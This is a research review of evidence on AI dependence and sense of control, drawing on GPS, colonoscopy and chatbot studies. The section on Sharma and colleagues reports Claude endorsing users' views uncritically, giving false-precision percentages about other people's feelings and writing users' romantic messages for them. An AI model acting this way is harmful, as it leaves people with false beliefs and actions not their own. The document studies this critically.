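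Some of the link between dependence and sense of direction also comes from the wording of the questions. People who agree with one dependence item in Dahmani and Bohbot's questionnaire report that they get lost easily in a new environment without GPS, which is close to reporting a poor sense of direction. In their sample, the dependence score correlated strongly with sense of direction (r = −0.58), while hours of GPS use showed no correlation. Researchers who ask people whether they depend on chatbots and whether they feel capable risk measuring the same belief twice.

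Topete and colleagues also asked participants whether people can become better navigators, and those who felt more dependent on GPS were less likely to think so (r = −0.29). This question is the closest in these studies to locus of control, because it concerns whether a person's own efforts make a difference. The correlation cannot show whether using GPS encourages people to think navigational ability is fixed or whether people who already think so see less point in practising.

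### Spatial anxiety

Spatial anxiety is how nervous people feel about finding their way, for instance in an unfamiliar place. It has more to do with how threatening a situation feels than with how skilled people think they are, although people who rate their skill lower tend to be more anxious (r = −0.52 in Topete's sample). A person can know she is a poor navigator without minding, particularly if her phone always gets her home.

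Topete and colleagues found that people who were more anxious used GPS more for everything except time and traffic estimates. It is again unclear whether the anxiety or the GPS use came first. Research by He and colleagues suggests that reliance on GPS leads to anxiety, whereas *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* cites evidence that anxiety leads to reliance. Researchers could test this by having nervous drivers practise without GPS for a few weeks and measuring their anxiety before and after.

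Neither scale measures how much control people feel they have while GPS is guiding them. A nervous driver with a working phone may feel in control, but this would be proxy control, like that of the person with a good lawyer. Her anxiety would return when the battery ran out. Researchers who study chatbots will need to ask how much control people feel both with and without the chatbot, since answers to a single question would mix the two.

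### Finding growths in the bowel without AI

Doctors have used medical AI for less time than drivers have used GPS, but hospitals keep detailed records of doctors' results. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. In the three months before, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the AI was on or off depending on the date, and they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations without it (p = 0.009). If the AI caused this fall, a few months of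 part-time use reduced the detection rate of endoscopists with decades of experience by about a fifth.

The before-and-after design does not rule out other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come. They also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so busier endoscopists may have hurried.

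The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. In those 734 examinations, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without AI a few months earlier. A randomized trial had shown that this system raises detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, then without it, endoscopists who had lost no skill would have found adenomas in about 25.3/1.2 ≈ 21% of patients, close to the actual 22.4%. That would suggest that the patients or the workload had changed. Alternatively, the endoscopists may have become less watchful even when the AI was on.

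Others questioned what the fall means even if the AI caused it. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. Endoscopists who can rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They argue that this is safe as long as hospitals schedule regular practice without AI and check results with and without it separately. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for well-designed trials.

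A larger study has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among the experienced endoscopists, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among the less experienced, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between before and after disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist had done each examination.

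These results do not rule out some deskilling. For the experienced endoscopists, the 95% interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. They also gained nothing from the AI, so they may have paid it little attention. Less experienced endoscopists normally improve with time, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

The two studies also covered different situations. The Polish endoscopists used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. A person who plans with a chatbot all week and alone on Sunday resembles the Polish endoscopists. If the comparison holds, she would plan badly that Sunday but might recover after a few weeks without the chatbot.

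Other evidence from colonoscopy is mildly reassuring. In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists who worked both with and without AI for three years, and reported in *Reply to Henry and East* that detection without AI did not decline. They acknowledged that the patients may have differed in ways they did not measure. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in later examinations, but it was a retrospective study of only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

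### Steering by the stars

Even if GPS does weaken people's navigation skills, that may not disempower them. To rate conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define disempowerment in *Who's in Charge?* as the extent to which an interaction with AI leaves a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really her own, or with actions that conflict with her values. They argue that losing a skill disempowers her only if she needs it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on that judgement. Someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS still knows where she is and gets where she wants to go.

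Even for navigation, the consequences of relying on a device depend on circumstances. Dahmani and Bohbot mention the Inuit, who traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars. In parts of northern Canada, the direct route on a GPS screen is often unsafe, and a traveller whose device breaks down can die. In a city, a traveller with the same problem loses a few minutes and perhaps has to ask a stranger for directions.

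Sharma and colleagues also define disempowerment by what happens to people, not by what they are able to do. A driver who has forgotten how to navigate is therefore not disempowered until her phone fails, although she is more exposed to that failure than she was before. How much this exposure matters depends on how often the tool fails and whether she notices. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot's plans work 90% of the time when it is working properly, that a person in practice makes a good plan alone 70% of the time, and that a person out of practice manages 40%. If the chatbot fails on a share *f* of occasions, relying on it is better than always planning alone when

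0.9(1 − *f*) + 0.4*f* > 0.7, so *f* < 40%.

That assumes she notices each failure and makes her own plan. If she follows the bad plan instead, and bad plans work only 10% of the time, relying on the chatbot is better only when *f* is below 25%.

The clearest difference between planning a life and driving is that failures are harder to notice. A driver learns within minutes that GPS has sent her to the wrong street, and after a few months she knows roughly how far to trust it. A bookkeeper who asks a chatbot whether she should move into teaching may need three years to find out whether its forecast was right, and she will never see how the other choice would have turned out. She therefore needs enough judgement to spot a poor forecast in advance, and that judgement may fade if she stops using it.

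The analogy would also fail if people work out what they want partly by planning. GPS needs a destination before it can start. If the bookkeeper has already decided to teach, she loses little by letting a chatbot schedule her revision around the exam date, even if she forgets how to do it herself. But she may have to imagine a week in a classroom, or work out what she would give up to afford the training, before she knows whether she wants to teach. If a chatbot did that planning for her, it would be making part of the choice. The GPS and colonoscopy studies don't cover this, because the drivers knew where they were going and the endoscopists knew what they were looking for.

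The loss would also have to be hard to reverse. Drivers can practise navigating on an ordinary trip, and if Pedersen and colleagues are right, endoscopists recover their skills just by working without AI. People make large decisions about work, marriage or where to live only a few times in their lives, so they have few chances to practise. But they could keep up many of the skills involved, such as estimating how long something will take, by making smaller plans.

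Sharma and colleagues' definition also leaves out people's sense of control. A nervous driver who reaches every destination with GPS is not disempowered under this definition, since her beliefs are accurate and she goes where she wants. She may still believe she could not manage without GPS, and avoid any trip where she might have to.

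## Records of what people ask chatbots to judge and decide

Two research groups have used chatbot records to count how often people hand personal matters to AI, including questions about what will happen. Both found signs that people do this more than they used to. Neither measured how much control people felt they had, so the records are better evidence of how often people delegate to AI than of how doing so affects them.

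### Eight ways to ask a personal question

Cheng and colleagues sorted personal questions by whether people ask AI to settle the matter, which the researchers call using it as an oracle, or to help them work it out. People can make either kind of request when they want to understand themselves or someone else, judge something, choose what to do, or write to someone.

| What the person wants to do | AI settles it (oracle) | AI helps the person think |
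|---|---|---|
| Understand herself or others | Interpreter: explains what something means | Contextualizer: offers several possible explanations |
| Judge something | Evaluator: gives a verdict or a prediction | Deliberator: sets out what bears on the judgement |
| Choose what to do | Decision-maker: picks a course of action | Strategist: maps the options and their consequences |
| Write to someone | Ghost-writer: decides what to say and writes it | Editor: improves a text the person has written |

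A person who asks a chatbot "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" wants it to evaluate her decision, while one who asks "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" wants help deliberating and still has to reach her own verdict.

In this scheme, "Will I be a teacher in three years?" is an oracle question, while asking what would happen if you applied this year or waited is not. But the evaluator role covers moral verdicts as well as predictions, and Cheng and colleagues did not count predictions separately, so none of their figures is a count of forecasts.

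Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each message to one of the eight roles or to a ninth category for everything else, such as coding, fiction and factual questions. Two human experts also sorted 219 of the messages, and the model agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. It was less reliable on the evaluator role, which matters most here. One expert put 42 messages in that role and the other put 34, and the model identified 27 in each case. It classed the question "Do you think our relationship will be better" as interpreter, while both experts classed it as evaluator. Such mistakes hardly affect the total number of oracle questions, because both are oracle roles, but they leave some requests for forecasts out of the evaluator count.

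The researchers first applied the method to nearly 69,000 prompts from two public collections, one of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and a smaller one from 2026. In both, more than 90% of the questions about what someone meant, or whether something was right, asked for an answer rather than help thinking it through. When people were choosing what to do, only about 45% asked the AI to choose.

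When people ask chatbots for forecasts, they nearly always ask for the answer itself. This is partly just how people talk. "Will she forgive me?" is the natural way to raise the subject, and almost nobody would ask a friend which factors might affect whether she forgives them. So asking for a verdict does not show that the person means to accept it.

### Fifty-two donated histories

Public collections are skewed because heavy users contribute a lot and people may hold back when they know strangers will read their messages. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a tool that labels every message in a person's whole ChatGPT or Claude history and lets the person share the labels without the text. They recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of the 932 people who started the first survey, 139 regularly used a chatbot for personal matters and had more than 50 conversations,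 and 52 of those completed the study. They had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026, of which 30,645 were personal questions that fitted one of the eight roles.

The researchers calculated the share of personal questions in each quarter that were oracle questions. This share rose over time (r = 0.80 between share and date, p < 0.001). The correlation indicates a steady rise but doesn't measure its size. The share of requests for interpretations and decisions grew, while the share of requests for a strategist shrank.

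The early quarters are a weak basis for a trend. The first contains 82 messages from three people and the last contains 23,714 from all 52, so the correlation partly compares different people. The rise also depends on the denominator. As a share of all messages, including coding and factual questions, oracle questions went from 7.3% in the first quarter to 13.0% in the last, but this trend could be due to chance (p = 0.11). When the researchers compared each person only with their own earlier messages, oracle questions' share of all messages was roughly flat (p = 0.24).

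One reason is that people asked the AI to write for them less often over time, which offset growth elsewhere. When writing and editing are excluded, the increase does appear within individuals. The odds that a personal question was an oracle question rose by a factor of 1.58 each year (p < 0.001). At that rate, someone who began with oracle questions making up half of their personal questions would reach about 61% a year later (1.58/2.58).

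The result most relevant to forecasts comes from the last two years of data. Between September 2024 and August 2026, a person's odds of asking for an evaluation (what to think of a situation, or how it would turn out) rose about 1.8-fold a year in messages about work and learning, and doubled each year in messages about relationships. The odds of asking the AI to make a decision did not change clearly in either. This trend is milder than the pooled figures suggest. The chatbots also improved a great deal over those years, and people may have asked for more evaluations because the evaluations had become more useful.

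The 52 participants can't represent chatbot users in general. They all lived in the United States, wrote in English and already used chatbots for personal matters. Another 87 people qualified but did not finish, and they may include those whose histories would have embarrassed them most. Participants could also have left conversations out. The sample is big enough to show that some people have moved towards oracle questions, but not how many.

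### What people thought they were asking

Before uploading anything, the participants ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. This was somewhat better than random guessing, which would be right one time in eight and give six or seven correct answers.

As a group, survey respondents underestimated how often they asked the AI to decide for them, ranking it fourth when it was first in the records. They overestimated its role as a deliberator, ranking it second when it was second to last. The survey's wording probably contributed to the second error, because it described this role as helping to "get more information to make a judgment", which fits many factual questions that the model had put in the ninth category. The wording doesn't explain the first error as easily. Perhaps people remember the evening they spent weighing up a move to another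 city and forget the dozens of times they asked what to cook or whether to send an email.

Cheng and colleagues then showed the participants charts of their own AI use and asked how it compared with their ideal. Of the participants, 25 said it was about right, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 4 said they used it less than they would like. When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgement, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. In written comments, 19 said they intended to rely less on AI as an oracle, while 7 wanted to use AI more.

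Some of the discomfort may come from the labels. The charts divided people's questions into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few adults would like to see a high percentage beside the first. One participant wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Cheng and colleagues took care not to suggest any harms of AI use in the survey, but these labels come close to doing so. They did not check whether anyone later asked different questions.

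A few comments touch directly on control. One participant asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" and explained that having too many decisions made them want something else to take over. Another, who wrote "I doubt myself a LOT", worried about doing or saying the wrong thing. A third handed decisions to AI under stress and went back to working things out alone when life returned to normal. All three described a feeling that came before they turned to the chatbot. This fits Bandura's account of why people choose proxy control, and compensatory control theory, better than the idea that chatbots made them feel powerless. But these are only three anecdotes, and people often explain their habits after the fact.

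### What leads people to ask for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people ask for verdicts because they are talking to an AI. They preregistered their plan and recruited 520 Americans. Each participant picked a type of decision they were facing, such as whether to apply for a job that seemed a stretch or whether to get back in touch with someone, and discussed it over six to eight turns. Of the participants, 266 knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers told the other 254 that their partner was another participant, but it was one of the same three AI models, instructed to play a person and with its replies delayed to make this believable.

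| | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that were oracle requests | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Share of messages asking the partner to decide | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| People who sent at least one oracle request | 65.4% | 51.2% |

The differences in oracle requests were clearly significant, and they remained so without the 68 people who had doubted that their partner was human. The second column shows that half of the participants asked a supposed stranger from the internet to settle something for them. People ordinarily ask for verdicts in conversation, and AI seems to make them do it more.

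The experiment does not show that people's ideas about AI caused the whole difference. A model playing a person probably writes differently from one acting as an assistant, and the researchers acknowledge that the style of the replies may have mattered. A cleaner design would have shown both groups the same replies under different labels, though participants might not have believed that a stranger wrote an assistant's prose.

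The extra requests did not seem to change people's final leanings. When everyone gave their leaning again at the end, the average shift was almost the same in the two groups (1.03 points with the AI and 1.06 with the supposed person, p = 0.80). People who had sent at least one oracle request shifted further than those who had sent none (1.16 points against 0.89), but they may have been less sure to begin with. If people were deferring to AI in particular, those who knew they were talking to one should have shifted further.

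The chatbot's own behaviour may also encourage such questions. In a three-week study, 1,015 people used a chatbot that agreed with them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable chatbot, 5.5% to the contrary one and 4.4% to the balanced one (p < 0.001). Cheng and colleagues report that oracle use rose significantly over the three weeks with the agreeable chatbot but not with the balanced one. However, this is weak evidence that the trends differed, because a direct test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.99).

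People only slightly prefer being given a verdict. The researchers trained several small models to leave more of the judgement to the user, then showed 198 people pairs of replies from before and after this training. People preferred the reply that left more of the judgement to them 46% of the time, and chose it 53% of the time when asked to imagine that they wanted to reason the matter out themselves. Only the first figure differs significantly from half. Training a chatbot on people's immediate preferences would push it slightly towards giving verdicts.

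### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for cases where handing over judgement to the chatbot might do harm. A small model screened out conversations where this is rarely a concern, such as coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the company was using its own model to study its own product.

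They rated three dangers. Reality distortion means that the AI could leave a person with false beliefs, for example by confirming a rare disease that she has diagnosed in herself from vague symptoms. In value judgement distortion, a person lets the AI decide what is right or what matters to her. In action distortion, she hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her values, such as what to write to a partner after a quarrel. The ratings concern the potential for each, since a conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are or what she did next. Anthropic's summary of the work gives approximately these rates:

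| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion was the most common of the three at the mild and moderate levels and the rarest at the severe level. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, regularly asking what to do about significant matters counts as moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life counts as severe. In other words, many people ask Claude for a decision now and then, but very few ask it to make many of their decisions, at least within one conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

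The rates are rough. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, where two people choosing levels at random would land within one level of each other 10 times in 16. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise. They are most useful for their order of magnitude, which is enough to tell that severe cases are rare but, because people hold many millions of conversations with chatbots every day, still numerous.

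### Percentages for other people's feelings

Forecasts appear in several of the worst patterns. Claude most often risked distorting someone's picture of reality by agreeing with it emphatically, and next most often by what Sharma and colleagues call false precision, giving a specific answer to something nobody can know. These answers were often about future outcomes, and even more often about other people's thoughts and feelings. In one group of conversations, users described a glance, an emoji or a slow reply, and Claude told them how the other person felt and gave percentages for what would happen. In another, it read tarot cards and predicted a partner's behaviour, with dates and degrees of certainty.

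The romantic scripts were the most extreme cases. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, Claude wrote every message a user sent to someone they were attracted to, chose the emojis, told the user to wait three or four hours before sending, and estimated the chances of success. Users came back after each reply to ask for the next message.

Such advice has the same form as a conditional forecast that helps a person decide, but it lacks comparable evidence. "70% if you wait until this evening, 40% if you write now" appears to show how much the user's action matters, as the bookkeeper's 60% and 35% do. The bookkeeper's figures could be based on records of what became of people who applied for teacher training, whereas no such records exist for one stranger's reaction to one message. A user who believes the figures might feel more control over the other person's reaction without having any more, so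 a forecast's conditional form is not enough to make it useful.

Some users regretted what they had done. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. One group of about 50 had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many said the words had not felt like theirs. The summary of these conversations includes phrases such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". An AI model wrote the summaries to protect privacy, so the phrases illustrate what users said but are not exact quotations.

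Few people who had come to believe something false expressed regret, and most went on believing it. Signs of such false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could detect a consequence only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. They would have missed, for example, someone who lost a friend after sending a message and never returned to that chat.

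Users' ratings of such conversations were high in the moment but low once people seemed to have acted on the answers. The exception was people who had adopted a false belief, whose ratings stayed above average. These ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which people had clicked a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

The drop in ratings after people had acted is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, which selected for unhappy users, so the low ratings cannot show how most people feel after acting on a chatbot's answer. The high approval from people with false beliefs does not have this problem. It supports the same caution about first impressions, because people who have been misled see no reason to complain.

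The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It rose within the riskiest topics too, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But people choose which conversations to rate. As the models made fewer basic errors, users may have had less reason to rate ordinary tasks, which would leave personal conversations as a larger part of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to discuss private matters. The donated histories show a change in the same direction, but in both sources it is hard to separate changes in who was counted from changes in what people do.

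### Why a record of delegation is not a record of felt control

Two people could ask a chatbot "should I take the job?" for different reasons. One has already decided to accept and wants to see whether the chatbot raises an objection she has missed. The other wants someone else to choose. Both messages would count as asking the AI to decide, although only the first person feels in control of the decision. Cheng and colleagues also did not follow what people did with the answers, so their records would look the same whether a person ignored the answer or obeyed it.

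A few users directly express a low sense of control. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as severely dependent, about 1 in 2,500, some people asked whether to shower or eat first and said that they could not make a decision. But the researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not tell whether these people had been more confident before they began using Claude. Many heavy users also had other serious troubles, such as illness, isolation or the end of a relationship, which can make people feel helpless.

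Delegation can also be a free choice. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself, and they do not count every lost skill as a loss of power either. Patients defer to doctors, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under another person's authority. Anthropic's summary describes the users in these conversations as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, in that they asked for the verdicts and scripts that Claude supplied.

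There is a good case for handing some decisions to a chatbot. Nobody has time to think hard about everything, and if the bookkeeper lets a chatbot choose her dinners and the order of her revision topics, she may have more attention left for deciding whether she wants to teach. She is exercising control when she decides what to hand over, and she can take it back. On this view, counting her oracle questions doesn't measure how free she is.

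People can choose to make each request without choosing the overall pattern they form. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the habit builds up too slowly for people to notice, and their survey gives this some support. Someone who mostly asks for decisions but believes she mostly asks for information has not knowingly chosen that arrangement. Individual requests are not always much of a choice either. One participant wrote that asking AI to help them work things out themselves "never felt like an option".

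The 52 donors are the only people in either study who saw their own totals, and they split almost evenly between those who found the amount about right and those who found it too much. This suggests that delegation people endorse when they see it and delegation they don't are both common among such users. Connecting this with felt control would take little extra work, because the donation tool already labels people's messages and surveys the same people. The researchers could ask donors how much influence they think they have over one decision they discussed with the chatbot, and ask again three months later, when the donors know what they did and how it turned out.

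## Surveys, interviews and panel studies of AI dependence

Surveys can measure how capable people feel, which chat records leave out. Most of these surveys concern AI dependence, meaning that people say they find it hard to do without AI or to limit their use of it. Dependence here is a questionnaire score, not a clinical diagnosis. Several research teams have compared this score with students' self-efficacy and disagree about whether dependent students feel more or less capable.

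### Four surveys with conflicting results

*AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* (Alqahtani, 2026) surveyed 227 students at three public universities in Riyadh. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated nine statements about dependence, such as feeling less confident when AI has not confirmed their work, and five about self-efficacy, or their ability to cope with their studies. Among otherwise similar students, those who scored one point higher on dependence scored 0.36 points higher on self-efficacy (0.25 in standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.39).

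Hours of use followed a different pattern in the same survey. Students who used AI for one to two hours a day scored 0.59 points lower on self-efficacy than equally dependent students who used it for less than an hour. Those who used it for more than four hours did not differ clearly from those who used it for less than an hour. Feeling unable to do without AI is therefore different from spending a lot of time with it, and a study that measures only one can miss the other.

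Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) surveyed 576 students aged 18 to 25 for *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency*. The more students trusted AI to do good work, the more they reported that relying on it had reduced their self-efficacy (a coefficient of 0.61) and their autonomy (0.56). Students who reported greater losses also reported more dependence. On average, though, students slightly disagreed with the statements about losing autonomy (2.64 out of 5).

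Two Chinese surveys also link AI dependence with lower confidence. *Supportive University Climate and AI Dependence Among Undergraduates* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the link among 1,142 undergraduates. *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students* reports it among 428 students and attributes it partly to less confident students feeling more stressed.

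| Survey | Students | What the confidence questions asked | What more dependent students reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alqahtani | 227 | Can you cope with your studies? | More confidence |
| Zhu and colleagues | 576 | Has using AI weakened your own ability? | More weakening |
| Lu and colleagues | 1,142 | Can you complete academic tasks? | Less confidence |
| *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students* | 428 | Are you academically capable? | Less confidence |

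### How the questions shape the answers

Part of the conflict may come from people who tend to agree with any statement. Agreeing raised a student's scores for both dependence and self-efficacy in the Riyadh survey, but for dependence and lost self-efficacy in the survey by Zhu and colleagues, so the habit would push the two surveys towards opposite conclusions. If it accounts for the same share of the variation in both scores, and the scores are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them equals that share. A habit that explained a quarter of the variation would produce a correlation of 0.25, about the size of Alqahtani's result. It can't easily explain the two Chinese surveys, in which students who said they were capable tended to report less dependence.

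Some dependence scales also count loss of control as part of dependence. The 22-item scale from which Alqahtani took his nine statements has a "loss of control" section. One item in it, quoted in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, is about trying to use AI less and never succeeding for long. Zhu and colleagues count "autonomy loss" as one of the two parts of dependence, with items such as "People around me have commented that I can't work/think without AI". If a researcher uses such a scale and finds that dependent people feel less in control, the result comes partly from how the scale defines dependence. The GPS questionnaire with an item on whether drivers get lost easily has the same flaw.

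Zhu and colleagues' questions about lost self-efficacy have a further problem. Students rated whether their ability to think independently had declined as they got used to AI. To answer, a student has to remember how capable she was before, judge how capable she is now and decide whether AI caused the difference. Her answer may be right, but people who donated their chat histories often misjudged even how they used AI.

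Possible overlap between the questions on erosion and dependence weakens the study's main claim, that trust in AI leads to dependence partly by eroding self-efficacy. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the link between trust and erosion by the link between erosion and dependence (0.612 × 0.441 = 0.270), then added the direct link between trust and dependence (0.357). By this calculation, erosion accounts for 0.270 of 0.627, or 43% of the total. But if the two sets of questions partly measure the same feeling, the calculation will show such a pathway even when nothing has eroded.

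Alqahtani's questions also don't specify whether students should imagine having AI when they rate their ability. A student who always has ChatGPT open could truthfully answer that she can handle her assignments and also that she couldn't do them without it. Some researchers include AI in the question. *Beyond Overlap* uses a self-efficacy scale on which people rate whether, "by using artificial intelligence", they can get what they want when someone opposes them. This measures people's confidence in themselves and a chatbot together, which is closer to proxy control than to self-efficacy. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* reports that students who felt empowered by AI were also more dependent on it. The two are compatible if the power comes from the tool.

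As with GPS, researchers could avoid this confusion by asking each question twice, once assuming people have the tool and once assuming they don't. A student might rate her confidence that she can write a good essay at 85 out of 100 with AI and 40 without it. The 45-point gap shows how much of her confidence depends on the tool, and asking both questions again a year later would show whether her confidence without AI had fallen.

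### Addiction, attachment and reliance

Many researchers borrow terms and questionnaires from addiction research. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use from 2023 to 2025, more than half of them on university students. They found that the studies used the same few labels for three different concerns: compulsive use, reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional attachment to a chatbot.

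Researchers often measured something other than what they said they were studying. The reviewers classified seven studies as describing the problem as reliance on AI for thinking, but only two of these used questions that mainly measured it. Three used questions about compulsive use, and two used a mixture of the two. Many teams had adapted scales for smartphone or social media addiction, and one took seven items from a scale for addiction to fast food. Teams that use such a scale are assuming that heavy AI use resembles an addiction, so a high score is not evidence that it does.

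One of the scales combined "I often use ChatGPT involuntarily" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and a preference for using ChatGPT to look up information. Someone who can't stop using the chatbot could therefore score about the same as someone who has not lost control and just finds it handy and pleasant.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, distinguishes depending on what AI can do from being attached to one particular AI companion, which an equally capable assistant could not replace. It proposes, without claiming an established syndrome, that the problem begins when someone repeatedly cannot adapt to changes in that relationship. Someone can be dependent without being attached. For example, a bookkeeper who would happily switch chatbots might still be unable to plan her week without one.

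Dagnino and colleagues found that compulsive use was consistently associated with depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so the association may arise because lonely people use chatbots more. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated 16 of 22 empirical studies of reliance on conversational AI and related topics as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Lu and colleagues cite estimates that about a third of undergraduates, or more than half in one Chinese study, are dependent on AI. There is no agreed diagnosis, so these figures depend heavily on the scale and cutoff researchers choose. In the four-week chatbot trial, average emotional dependence stayed near the bottom of the scale, which also gives little support to claims of widespread addiction. Some people may well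 be unable to stop using AI, but these surveys are a poor way to count them.

### Following employees for a year

Repeated surveys can show which change came first if researchers measure every variable more than once. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* (Wen, Lei and Liu, 2025) followed 1,108 employees through three surveys over a year. The personnel departments of six companies sent the invitation to their subsidiaries, and participants worked in internet and pharmaceutical firms, publishing groups and high schools.

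In June 2024 the researchers measured dependence on AI, using statements such as "I rely too much on AI". They also measured engagement at work, meaning energy, dedication and absorption. They measured work self-efficacy six months later and engagement again six months after that.

Employees who were more dependent on AI in June had lower self-efficacy in December (−0.38 in standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.44 to −0.32). They were also less engaged a year after the first survey (−0.36), even compared with people who started out equally engaged. Wen and colleagues calculate that lower self-efficacy accounted for about 40% of the link between dependence and engagement. The part not explained by self-efficacy was stronger among men.

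The researchers measured dependence only in June and self-efficacy only in December, so they can't tell whether anyone's self-efficacy fell or whether dependence lowered it. Suppose, with invented figures, that dependence and self-efficacy had a correlation of −0.5 in June, and that self-efficacy in June and December had a correlation of 0.76. Dependence in June would then have a correlation of −0.5 × 0.76 = −0.38 with self-efficacy in December, even if it had no effect on it. Self-doubt could also lead people to agree that they rely "too much" on AI. About 62% of these employees used AI for less than half an hour a day.

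### Testing both directions

Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, surveyed 387 undergraduates in Chinese language and literature four times between February and November 2025. Each time, the students rated how much they relied on AI for literary writing, for example to come up with ideas, and how confident they were that they could write original work, such as a short story, in their own voice.

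Their method separates differences between students from changes within each student. It splits every score into the student's usual level over the year and her deviation from it on that occasion. If *r* is her deviation in reliance and *c* her deviation in confidence, both in standard deviations, the results were approximately

next *r* = 0.32*r* − 0.28*c*

next *c* = 0.42*c* − 0.09*r*

A student whose confidence drops one standard deviation below its usual level tends to rely on AI 0.28 standard deviations more than usual at the next survey (p < 0.001). Unusually high reliance had a smaller effect on later confidence (−0.09), which could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

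Du and Yu warn against concluding that reliance does no harm to confidence. They simulated 2,000 studies like theirs, and an effect of −0.09 reached statistical significance in only 53% of them. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 700 students. The evidence that falling confidence comes before reliance is much better, though another event could cause both. For example, a bad mark might lower a student's confidence at once and lead her to use AI for the next assignment.

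The equations also predict that a single drop in confidence will not start a spiral in which self-doubt and reliance feed each other until a person can do nothing alone. After a drop of one standard deviation, they predict that reliance will be 0.28 above its usual level at the next survey, 0.21 at the second and 0.12 at the third, while confidence recovers. This holds even if the weak effect of reliance on confidence is real. Students' average confidence also hardly changed over the year, staying between 3.21 and 3.23 out of 5. These averages would not reveal a slow decline over many years or a spiral in a few students.

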